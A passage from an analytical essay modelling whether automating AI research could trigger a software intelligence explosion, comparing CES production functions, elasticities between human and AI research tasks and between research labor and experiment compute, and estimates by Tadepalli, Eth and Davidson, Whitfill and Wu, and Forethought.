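L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ_T)).

Without AI, research capacity is L, so the factor after L is the limit as a multiple of human-only research. With σ_T = 0.5, the exponent is −2, so automating half the tasks allows at most 4 times human-only research, and automating 90 percent allows at most 100 times.

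The factor of 4 combines two effects. People have half as many tasks to cover, so they can put twice as much work into each. If research needed all its tasks in fixed proportions (σ_T = 0), that doubling would be the whole gain. At σ_T = 0.5, the laboratory can also partly make up for limited human work by doing far more of the automated work, such as running more analyses of each result, which contributes the other factor of 2.

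The limit depends strongly on σ_T:

| σ_T | Half the tasks automated | 90 percent automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 |
| 0.83 | 59 | 760,000 |

No one has estimated σ_T directly. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which he takes from a model of economic growth, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the maximum speedup at 90 percent automation goes from modest to so large that other limits would matter first.

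These multiples also measure research capacity, not the pace of progress. In the research equation, progress depends on R^λ, where λ is the discount for parallel work. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in capacity makes progress only ten times faster.

The ceiling also depends on the baseline. Suppose a laboratory has automated half its tasks at σ_T = 0.5, and its effective compute already equals its human staff, so X = L. Its research capacity is 2L and the limit is still 4L, so unlimited AI labor would only double its current research. The general ceiling formula a^(1/ρ) also gives 2 here, because it assumes a start with equal inputs. One person could therefore quote a ceiling of 4, relative to human-only research, and another a ceiling of 2, relative to current research, without disagreeing. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the limit is 100L, which is 50 times current research if X =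 L and 10 times if X = 9L. Frontier laboratories already use a lot of AI labor, so a multiple of human-only research overstates how much faster they could still become.

### When AI and people become perfect substitutes

The formula for R assumes that people have left the automated tasks, which only makes sense if there is enough AI labor to cover them. Suppose AI can do 80 percent of a laboratory's tasks, but X only equals L. If AI did all of those tasks alone, each would receive 1.25L of work, while each human-only task received 5L. People would add more by helping AI. Research capacity is highest when 60 percent of people work on the automated tasks, which gives every task 2L. Capacity is then L + X, as if AI and people were one interchangeable workforce.

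In general, this happens when α is above the threshold

α* = X/(L+X).

Above the threshold, AI and people are perfect substitutes at the margin, and automating more tasks adds nothing, just as in the economy-wide model when machines are scarce. Below the threshold, the elasticity between AI and human research labor is σ_T. A single elasticity between AI and human researchers therefore makes little sense for a laboratory whose chips, software and staff are changing.

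The next table gives research capacity as a multiple of human-only research, with σ_T = 0.5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | X = L | X = 9L | X = 99L | X unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 80% | 2 | 9 | 22 | 25 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| 95% | 2 | 10 | 86 | 400 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

In the row for 50 percent, raising effective compute from 9L to 99L adds only 10 percent. In the column for X = 9L, automating beyond 90 percent adds nothing. Large gains require both more effective compute and more automation.

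A laboratory can also cross the threshold in either direction, so easy substitution today can simply mean that AI labor is still scarce. With X = L and 80 percent of tasks automatable, managers would see AI and engineers replacing each other one for one, and might conclude that AI could replace the remaining engineers too. If better software then made the same chips nine times as productive, the threshold would rise from 50 to 90 percent, putting the laboratory below it, and the tasks that still needed people would hold back the research.

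### Two conditions for an explosion

So far α and ν have been fixed. In a software intelligence explosion, better AI raises both, while the staff and the chips stay the same. Tadepalli ties both to the level of AI technology, A:

1 − α = A^(−μ) and ν = c × A^η.

When A rises by 1 percent, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent, and efficiency rises by η percent. The constant c only sets the units.

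The growth rate of technology is δ × R^λ × A^(−β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R grows in proportion to A^m, this rate changes in proportion to A^(λm−β), so progress speeds up only if λm is greater than β. To find m, Tadepalli uses two facts about R. It can't exceed the combined workforce, L + X, in which X grows as A^η. It also can't exceed the human-bottleneck limit, which grows as A^(μ/(1−σ_T)). In the long run, R grows at the slower of these two rates. An explosion therefore needs both

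λη > β (efficiency) and λμ > (1−σ_T) × β (capability).

Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives a return that must exceed 1. Efficiency returns, λη/β, are the returns to research, r, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns, λμ/((1−σ_T)β), count doublings of the human-bottleneck limit instead of doublings of efficiency.

σ_T appears only in the capability condition, where it sets how much automation it takes to double the limit. At σ_T = 0.5, the human-only share has to fall from 50 percent to 35, then to 25, then to 18. At σ_T = 0 it has to halve each time, and at 0.83 it only has to fall from 50 percent to 44 and then to 40. Perfect knowledge of σ_T would reveal nothing about whether the efficiency condition holds. In Tadepalli's central calibration, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45. Putting σ_T = 0 into his formula, with his other inputs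 unchanged, lowers the capability returns to about 1.35, which is still enough. On these numbers, the elasticity between tasks matters less than how fast AI becomes cheaper to run, although his simulations leave both conditions uncertain.

Three hypothetical laboratories show why improvement on one side can't replace improvement on the other. In each, λ, β and σ_T equal 0.5, and the starting values are X = L and A = 1. The table gives the growth rate of technology as a multiple of its starting value.

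| Level of technology, A | Efficiency improves fast, capability slowly (η = 2, μ = 0.25) | Capability improves fast, efficiency slowly (η = 0.5, μ = 1) | Both improve fast (η = 2, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 5.7 |

By A = 64, the laboratory with fast efficiency gains has AI labor equivalent to 4,096 times its human staff. But AI can do only 65 percent of the laboratory's tasks, so it does only 8 times as much research as its people could do alone. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Tasks that improve slowly account for a growing share of the cost and eventually determine how fast total output grows.

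The laboratory with fast capability gains is instead short of effective compute. AI can do 98 percent of its tasks by A = 64, but its effective compute has grown only to 8 times the human staff. Each newly automated task spreads the same chips more thinly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add AI workers. In Jones's equation, growth slows when the research workforce never grows, even if the workforce can do a wider range of jobs.

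Both conditions describe the long run. A laboratory that quickly automates a lot of work can speed up for a while even if it fails one of them, but chips or the remaining human tasks will limit its speed later. The conditions also don't give a date or a size for the speedup. Predicting how fast research will be in three years requires the levels of α and X, as well as how fast they change.

### When AI does every research task

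Eth and Davidson begin their analysis at the point where AI can do all the tasks. They call such systems ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), which could stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. In the task model, this means α = 1. The human-only term disappears from the formula for research capacity, and R becomes L + X, which is close to X once AI workers greatly outnumber people. The elasticity between tasks and the capability condition both drop out, leaving only the condition λη > β, which is equivalent to r > 1.

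Eth and Davidson also count progress differently. Their toy model of AI researchers writing papers allows only efficiency gains, but in their full analysis, a capability improvement counts as one doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. They think including such improvements could plausibly double an estimate of r based on efficiency alone. In the task model, by contrast, giving AI a wider range of tasks can't make up for low efficiency returns. This difference disappears once automation is complete, because no research tasks are left to add. AI can then improve only by doing each task better or with less compute, and Tadepalli counts both as efficiency.

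Before that point, the difference between nearly full and full automation depends on how much AI labor there is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems do. Frontier companies employ thousands, so X might be about 1,000 times L. With σ_T = 0.5, research capacity would then be 93 times human-only research at 90 percent automation, 294 times at 95 percent and 926 times at 99 percent. At 99.9 percent it would be 1,001 times, the same as with full automation. Going from 90 to 99 percent would therefore increase research capacity about tenfold, while automating the last 0.1 percent would make no difference until efficiency improves further.

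Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first AI able to do all the work needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. For a company with a few thousand researchers, X would roughly equal L, and the threshold would be 50 percent. Such a company would do twice as much research as its people alone whether AI could handle half the tasks or all of them. Research would not speed up immediately when AI became able to do every task, but would accelerate later, as the systems came to need less computation.

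### Does automation ever finish?

Since 1 − α = A^(−μ) never reaches zero, people always keep some tasks in Tadepalli's model. He considers this an advantage because the speed of automation is easier to observe today than when it will be complete. But he also says that the model doesn't suit a world where AI does all research, and that some experts expect something close to that within a few years.

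If all research tasks are automated, the capability condition no longer matters. Growth could then become explosive even if human tasks had been shrinking too slowly for an explosion, provided that efficiency returns are above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that full automation within a few years should be taken seriously. Its evidence includes Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

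That is a fast rise but weak evidence about the last few percent of tasks. The figure is a company's rating of its own work, and Anthropic published the total without a list of which tasks AI does. If 26 percent were the true α and σ_T were 0.5, the human-bottleneck limit would be only 1.8 times human-only research. The comparison is rough because AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead, but it shows how much of the possible speedup depends on tasks that AI doesn't yet do on its own. The same article acknowledges that no empirical data exist on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold research back.

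The model could also be too optimistic if some tasks never become automatable. If 1 percent of research always needs people, capacity could never exceed 10,000 times human-only research at σ_T = 0.5, or 100 times at σ_T = 0. Progress would eventually slow down, so this would not count as a software intelligence explosion under the formal definition. But with λ = 0.5, research at those limits would produce progress 100 times or 10 times faster, respectively, than people alone could at the same level of technology.

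The fixed list of tasks is another simplification. As AI does more of the research, checking its work may become a larger job, and laboratories may want people to do it even when AI could. The human-only share could then stop falling, or rise, while AI kept improving. A constant μ is a convenient assumption between full automation and a permanent human-only share, but current data don't show that the share will keep falling smoothly to the end.

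### Quality and quantity within a task

Tadepalli rejects the idea that enough students could replace Radford, but he keeps a narrower version of it. Within a single task, he treats quality and compute savings as interchangeable, so an AI that does the task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately with much less compute. He finds this easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

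How plausible this is depends on the task. If the task is to fix a bug and an automatic test can check the fix, a hundred cheap attempts may well be as good as one expert attempt. If the task is to choose a research direction, a hundred mediocre proposals help only if someone can recognize the good one, which takes much the same judgment as thinking of it. The objection about students and Radford then applies within a single task. Cheaper AI would raise X in the formula without improving the choice, so effective compute would overstate how much useful work AI does.

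The same assumption can also understate progress. AI that becomes better than any person at choosing research directions appears in the model only as a cheaper supply of ordinary work, and Tadepalli notes that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. Ord makes a related criticism of models that measure AI by its computational efficiency. He says they describe a "labour explosion" and regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research to raise their own intelligence. But they are a lower bound only if the extra labor is as useful as they assume, and it may not be for tasks like choosing a direction.

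Superhuman AI skill at some research tasks wouldn't remove the bottleneck from the others. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, studies a research team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. (He is not the Charles Jones of the research equation.) In his model, making AI 1 percent better at the tasks it already does speeds up research by 1 percent times AI's share of the budget. That share falls as AI improves, because the team needs to spend less on the automated tasks.

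Suppose AI does half the tasks, the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and AI initially costs as much per unit of work as people do. AI then receives half of the budget, and a 1 percent improvement in its productivity speeds research up by half a percent. If AI becomes 100 times more productive per dollar, research goes 3.3 times faster, AI's share of the budget drops to 9 percent, and a further 1 percent improvement speeds research up by only 0.09 percent. Infinitely productive AI would make research 4 times faster. This is the human-bottleneck limit again, except that Jones's team can hire as many people as its budget allows, while Tadepalli's staff is fixed.

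So AI quality matters most when it lets AI take over a task that only people could do before. If research taste is among the last of those tasks, acquiring it would count as a capability gain, possibly a very large one. At σ_T = 0.5, cutting the human-only share from 2 percent to 1 percent quadruples the limit.

### Compute for training and experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips a laboratory needs to train new systems and test ideas. In a real laboratory, chips running AI researchers can't be used for either, and he calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

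Training compute does enter his calibration indirectly. AI's ability to complete longer tasks has grown partly because developers trained each generation of systems with more compute. They couldn't keep doing that in an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, so he credits software with only 46 percent of that growth when he calculates the capability returns.

Training also takes time. In the model, a rise in A immediately makes AI cheaper and able to do more tasks, but in practice the improvement often has to wait for a new system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop its generation time. He shows that if this time stays fixed, capabilities can't reach a vertical asymptote, however quickly the improvements grow. The model's explosion ends in such an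 asymptote, so it implicitly requires generation times that shrink toward zero.

Eth and Davidson think laboratories could shorten training runs. If software made training 30 times more efficient, a laboratory could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and a factor of 10 to train a more powerful system. It could also improve existing systems without retraining them from scratch. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. However, efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to train better systems.

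Experiments are harder to avoid, because AI systems doing research need them, much as people do, to find out which ideas work. How much this would slow research depends on how well additional thinking, by people or AI, can substitute for the computing power used to run experiments.

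## Between research labor and experiment compute

AI research uses compute in two ways. Some chips run AI workers, which supply research labor. Other chips run experiments, which usually means training a small or partial model to see whether an idea works. In the compute elasticity, σ_C, "compute" refers only to the chips that run experiments.

A laboratory that stops hiring engineers and runs coding agents on its own chips has replaced people with compute, but σ_C does not apply, because the laboratory has only exchanged one kind of research labor for another. If a laboratory has enough compute for only two of the ten experiments it wanted, its researchers might spend an extra week working out which two would be most informative. If they learn almost as much as they would have from all ten, labor has substituted for experiment compute.

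AI companies publish little about how they divide their compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that a leading company would use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI workers and 35 percent for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but they found almost no data on how large that share is.

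A shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress more once AI does the research. One rough guess is that a fivefold cut in compute would make progress about 2 times slower at a laboratory with human researchers and about 3.5 times slower at a fully automated one, because the automated laboratory would lose workers as well as experiments.

A laboratory can also move chips between AI workers and experiments. If labor and experiment compute are gross complements, better software makes AI workers so plentiful that experiments become the better use of a chip. At σ_C = 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in the efficiency of AI workers should lead the laboratory to cut its ratio of worker chips to experiment chips tenfold. The gain is limited, because a laboratory that already gives half of its research chips to experiments can at most double its experiment compute.

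### How σ_C changes the condition for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* adds experiment compute to Charles Jones's research equation. The model starts when an AI system can replace human researchers completely, and it holds the stock of chips and the human staff fixed. Research input is

R = [a × E^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ_C.

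E is experiment compute, a is its weight, and L is research labor, which is people plus AI workers. The number of AI workers grows in proportion to software efficiency, A. The growth rate of A is still δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

As software improves, L grows without limit while E stays fixed. Whether the growth rate of A keeps rising depends on how much the extra labor increases R.

| σ_C | Growth of R in the long run | Condition for an explosion | In terms of r = λ/β |
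|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Stops at a ceiling | β below 0 | None, since a positive r always fails |
| Exactly 1 | In proportion to A^(1−a) | (1−a)λ > β | r > 1/(1−a) |
| Above 1 | In proportion to A | λ > β | r > 1 |

A β below 0 would mean that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without AI workers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So in practice, a σ_C below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion in their model.

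When σ_C = 1, the threshold for an explosion depends on the weight a. If a is 0.5, r has to exceed 2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. An r of 1.5, which is within that range, would be enough for an explosion if σ_C were above 1, but not if σ_C were exactly 1 and compute had half the weight.

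These conditions describe the very long run, and they make the exact boundary at 1 seem more important than it is. With a = 0.5, research can speed up 512-fold before it reaches the ceiling if σ_C = 0.9, and more than 500,000-fold if σ_C = 0.95. Both values technically rule out an explosion, but physical limits on software might stop progress long before the ceiling did.

### An estimate from four laboratories

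Whitfill and Wu also made the first attempt to estimate σ_C from the behavior of AI companies. A company that minimizes its costs uses more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In a CES function, the relationship is

ln(E/H) = σ_C × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant,

where H is the number of employees. A regression of the left side on relative prices therefore gives σ_C as the slope. This treats human staff as the only research labor, so it assumes that AI contributed none before 2025.

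Their data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run to 2024. The sample has 27 firm-years, each one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come partly from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI and partly from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental cost, per unit of calculation, of the chips each company probably used. Each company gets its own constant, so permanent differences between companies do not affect the slope.

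The raw-compute version of the regression gives a σ_C of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to wages.

Whitfill and Wu worried that this ignores the growth of models. An experiment that was informative for a 2018 model may be too small to reveal what works in a 2024 model. They therefore ran another version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

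N = x × E/T.

T is the compute that the company uses to train its models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full run, x is 1,000. The price of one near-frontier experiment is the price of compute multiplied by T/x, so the regression has an extra term for training compute. This version gives a σ_C of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

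The two versions lead to opposite interpretations of the same trend. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and its share of research spending rose. That looks like gross substitution, as with AI's share of income in the whole economy. But training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Measured this way, compute gained share while its price rose, which looks like gross complementarity.

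Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
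| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row uses wages for skilled workers in each company's area to isolate wage changes that did not come from AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute estimates fall on both sides of 1, the boundary in their model. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate to 0.89, although that is within about one standard error of 1. From 2020 onward, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so those years alone are not enough to tell whether σ_C is above or below 1.

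### The data behind the estimate

The weakest variable is experiment compute, because no company has published a history of it. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, so experiment compute in their data is always one third of training compute.

In the near-frontier version, this makes the number of experiments, N, constant, even though the regression is supposed to show how companies trade experiments against labor. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

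The regression's left side, ln(E/H), equals ln T − ln 3 − ln H, and ln T is also an explanatory variable on the right. The coefficient on relative prices therefore comes entirely from headcount. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 0.1 percent more employees. This is informative about σ_C only if experiment compute was actually one third of training compute throughout. The regression also explains 98 percent of the variation largely because training compute appears on both sides.

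The raw-compute estimate has a related problem. In effect, it compares training compute per employee with relative prices. But training compute also grew because investors gave these companies much more money and because larger models worked better. Chips became cheaper over the same years, so with 27 observations from four growing companies, a regression can easily attribute that growth to prices.

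Other evidence casts doubt on the one-third ratio. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including $3 billion that press reports called training and an estimated $2 billion for research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models made up only 9.6 percent of the total. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If all of the rest counts as experiment compute, the ratio of experiment compute to final training compute is about 9 to 1 rather than 1 to 3.

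A ratio that changed over time would bias the slope, whereas an error in its level would only shift the constant. Denain and Wu (the same Cheryl Wu) found that final training runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers. Other research compute was therefore 3 to 9 times final training compute across the three companies. These figures have wide error bars, and they measure spending rather than calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computing than of the cost. Still, if the ratio differs threefold between companies in a single period, it is hard to believe that it stayed constant at four companies for up to eleven years.

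Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute, perhaps using AI labor instead of people to save money. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

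The three answers would be enough to tell whether σ_C is above or below 1. Suppose a manager expects progress to be 1.33 times as fast with twice the researchers or twice the compute, and twice as fast with both. Multiplying the separate gains gives about 1.8, less than the joint gain of 2, so the inputs are gross complements. If each separate gain were 1.41, the product would be 2, the Cobb–Douglas case. If each were 1.5, the product would be 2.25, and the inputs would be gross substitutes. The comparison works for any value of λ, since the discount for parallel work affects all three answers in the same way. But it covers only a doubling, and the relevant change in research labor could be a thousandfold.

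### What counts as the compute input

Better data alone would not settle the matter, because the answer also depends on how E is defined. The simplest choice is raw compute, which stays constant while AI labor grows if the number of chips is fixed. Most ceilings on acceleration are based on this assumption.

Forethought, which also doubts that elasticities from other industries apply to AI research, argues that the input to research is experiments, not chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the models in those experiments stay equally capable. A × E therefore replaces E in the formula for R. Since L is also nearly proportional to A, both inputs grow together, and R grows in proportion to A whatever the value of σ_C, even if the inputs are perfect complements. The condition for an explosion is then r > 1.

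This depends on software improvements reducing the compute needed for experiments as much as they reduce the compute needed to run AI workers. Experiments consist mostly of training, while AI workers use inference, and some methods that reduce inference compute don't reduce training compute. Let κ be the percentage by which the compute needed for an experiment falls when the compute needed to run an AI worker falls by 1 percent. If σ_C is below 1, R eventually grows in proportion to A^κ, and an explosion requires r > 1/κ. If κ is 0.5, r has to exceed 2.

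No one has measured κ. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If the compute needed for experiments fell at the small-scale rate and the compute needed to run AI workers fell at the frontier rate, κ would be about 0.44 and r would have to exceed 2.3. This is only an illustration, because both rates describe training. κ could also rise if more experiments consisted of generating data with existing models, which is inference.

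The case for near-frontier experiments as the input is that a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it at close to the scale of the model they plan to build. Better software lets a laboratory do more with both its experiment chips and its training chips, so A cancels out of E/T. If the laboratory keeps using the same number of chips for its largest runs, the number of near-frontier experiments never grows, and σ_C matters as much as it does for raw compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that, on the limited evidence available, a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. It leaves open whether they do, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better.

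Forethought has two replies to the near-frontier view. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, which would raise x. AI workers could help with this, since designing informative small tests is itself research. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't.

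One gap in the historical reply is that the number of researchers grew many times over in the same period. If people were the scarce input, this growth could have sustained progress despite fewer large experiments. But people would then have to have been scarce throughout a decade in which researchers regularly complained about a lack of compute. The history also covers the whole world. A single leading company may have expanded its experiment compute about as fast as its training runs, which would have kept its number of near-frontier experiments level.

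A laboratory could also stop enlarging its models and instead train systems of the same capability with less and less compute, which lowers T and allows more near-frontier experiments on the same chips. At least at first, this would produce an explosion in how efficiently AI runs rather than in how capable it is. The laboratory could later use its much larger AI workforce, or its more efficient algorithms, to train a more capable system.

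The choice of input also changes the estimates of σ_C. If fixed-capability experiments are the right input, their price fell faster than the price of raw compute, because software improved too. The raw-compute regression then understates the price change that accompanied the increase in compute per employee, and so overestimates σ_C. The corrected σ_C is a weighted average of 2.58 and 1, so it cannot fall below 1, and the faster software improved, the closer it is to 1. If software efficiency doubled three times for every doubling of wages relative to the price of compute, σ_C would be about 1.4.

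| Compute input | With fixed chips and better software | Estimate from the 27 firm-years | Condition for an explosion if σ_C is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Stays fixed | 2.58 | β below 0 |
| Fixed-capability experiments | Grows | Between 1 and 2.58 | r > 1, or r > 1/κ if experiments get cheaper more slowly than AI workers |
| Near-frontier experiments | Stays fixed, unless extrapolation improves or training runs shrink | About 0 | β below 0, unless extrapolation improves or training runs shrink |

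So a σ_C near 0 is a reason to expect a bottleneck only if researchers need near-frontier experiments. If fixed-capability experiments are enough, the same value would allow an explosion as long as r is high enough. Neither extreme seems likely to hold for all of AI research. Researchers may be able to test a more efficient way to clean training data on a tiny model, but they can only test a method for keeping very large training runs stable on large ones.

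Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ_C between 0.83 and 1. It puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. Here, an explosion means a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year without new hardware, which is a higher bar than faster progress.

### Whether research is balanced today

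The usual ceiling of about 6 at ρ = −0.4 assumes that labor and compute are equally important now. A critic of Forethought's calculation illustrated the problem with this assumption by imagining a world that has all of today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical AI company employee. With ρ = −0.5, Bob could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress at most fourfold, yet today's laboratories already work far more than four times faster than he would.

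Bob wrongly assumes that labor and compute start out balanced. His research is so short of labor that compute's share s in the CES formula is tiny, which makes the ceiling s^(1/ρ) enormous. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a world with today's researchers and one abacus, where more compute would help enormously and more researchers would hardly help at all.

History raises a similar difficulty for any low σ_C between labor and raw compute. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the current era of AI, the compute available for experiments grew roughly 100 million-fold, while research labor grew perhaps 3,000-fold. If ρ was −0.4 throughout and the two inputs are balanced now, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that 1 percent more researchers would have added less than 0.02 percent to research. If the inputs were instead balanced in 2012,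 labor would be so scarce now that enough additional labor could speed up research about 30,000-fold. Neither result is believable, so if raw compute is the right input, σ_C is probably closer to 1.

The near-frontier version avoids this objection. The number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less than raw compute, and research labor, adjusted for declining average quality and duplicated effort, may have grown only about tenfold in a decade. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise in labor lowers labor's output elasticity from 0.5 to about 0.28. More researchers would still help, which fits the high salaries laboratories pay.

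The objection also doesn't show that research is unbalanced today. Laboratories spend heavily on both researchers and chips and want more of each, so neither can be close to worthless at the margin. But s could still fall anywhere in a wide range. If laboratories minimize costs, compute's share of research spending can stand in for s. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 salaries at about $700 million and its research compute at $1 billion. On those figures, s is 0.59 and the remaining ceiling at ρ = −0.4 is 3.8. If nearly all of Epoch AI's $5 billion estimate counts as experiment compute, s is about 0.87 and the ceiling is only 1.4.

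Guesses about how much extra inputs would raise output imply a smaller compute share than the spending data do. One observer supposes that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, which implies a compute share of about 0.29 and a ceiling of 22. The conflict with the spending data suggests that laboratories do not simply minimize costs, perhaps because they can't hire good researchers fast enough. If so, the method behind Whitfill and Wu's regressions is also in doubt, because it assumes cost minimization. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling ranges from 1.4 to 22, depending on how scarce compute is today.

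Another informal guess, based partly on asking people in the field, is that researchers would work about 2.5 times slower with ten times less compute, once they had adapted. The person who made it used Cobb–Douglas, where this implies a compute exponent of 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. The guess fits gross complements equally well. With σ_C = 0.5 and a compute weight of one-sixth, a tenfold cut in compute also slows research 2.5-fold. But if labor grew without limit while compute stayed fixed, research speed would also grow without limit under Cobb–Douglas, whereas under gross complements it could rise at most sixfold.

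Asking researchers about a larger cut in compute could distinguish the two. With a hundred times less compute, research would be about 6 times slower under Cobb–Douglas and 17.5 times slower under the alternative. Researchers would find the question hard to answer, though, since nobody in the field today works with so little.

### A ceiling that can move

A different criticism is that the CES function describes research at a single moment, while an explosion is a process over time. Even if a flood of AI workers could speed up research only sixfold this month, the ideas they found would make next month's experiments and workers more productive. On this view, the analysis should begin with the research equation and let accumulated ideas improve both inputs. Written with the terms above, and with κ again measuring how much software improvements cheapen experiments, that approach gives an explosion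 with fixed chips when

λ × [aκ + (1−a)] > β.

The criticism is right that a static ceiling can't settle the question. If software cuts the compute each experiment needs by a factor of ten, a ceiling of 5.7 times today's research input becomes 57 times. But the condition above is derived from the Cobb–Douglas form, which multiplies powers of compute and labor. That form assumes that σ_C is 1, so it rules out a hard bottleneck without answering the argument for one. The two approaches are compatible, and Whitfill and Wu already put a CES function inside a research equation, but their model leaves out κ.

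A hypothetical laboratory shows how σ_C and κ interact. It has a fixed stock of chips, and AI does all the research. The parameters are λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (so r = 1.5) and a = 0.5. The table gives the growth rate of software efficiency as a multiple of the initial growth rate.

| Software efficiency, A | σ_C = 0.71, κ = 0 | σ_C = 1, κ = 0 | σ_C = 0.71, κ = 0.5 | σ_C = 0.71, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
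| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 6.3 |

If better software doesn't make experiments more efficient, progress slows down at either value of σ_C, although more gradually at 1. If software progress reduces the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed for AI workers, progress accelerates even though the inputs are gross complements. In the intermediate case, research stays slightly above its starting pace until software is at least a hundred times more efficient, and slows down only later. For several years, an observer would have trouble distinguishing this case from one that leads to an explosion.

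## How the three elasticities fit together in one model

Tadepalli's laboratories needed no experiments, and the laboratory at the end of the last section had already automated every research task. A real laboratory needs experiments and still has research tasks it hasn't automated, and the AI it builds enters an economy that also depends on human work. Each of the three elasticities of substitution describes one stage of this process. The output of each stage is an input to the next, so the three production functions can be nested.

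### Three production functions, one inside another

In the innermost stage, people and AI workers divide up the research tasks and produce research labor, S. Tadepalli's task model describes this stage:

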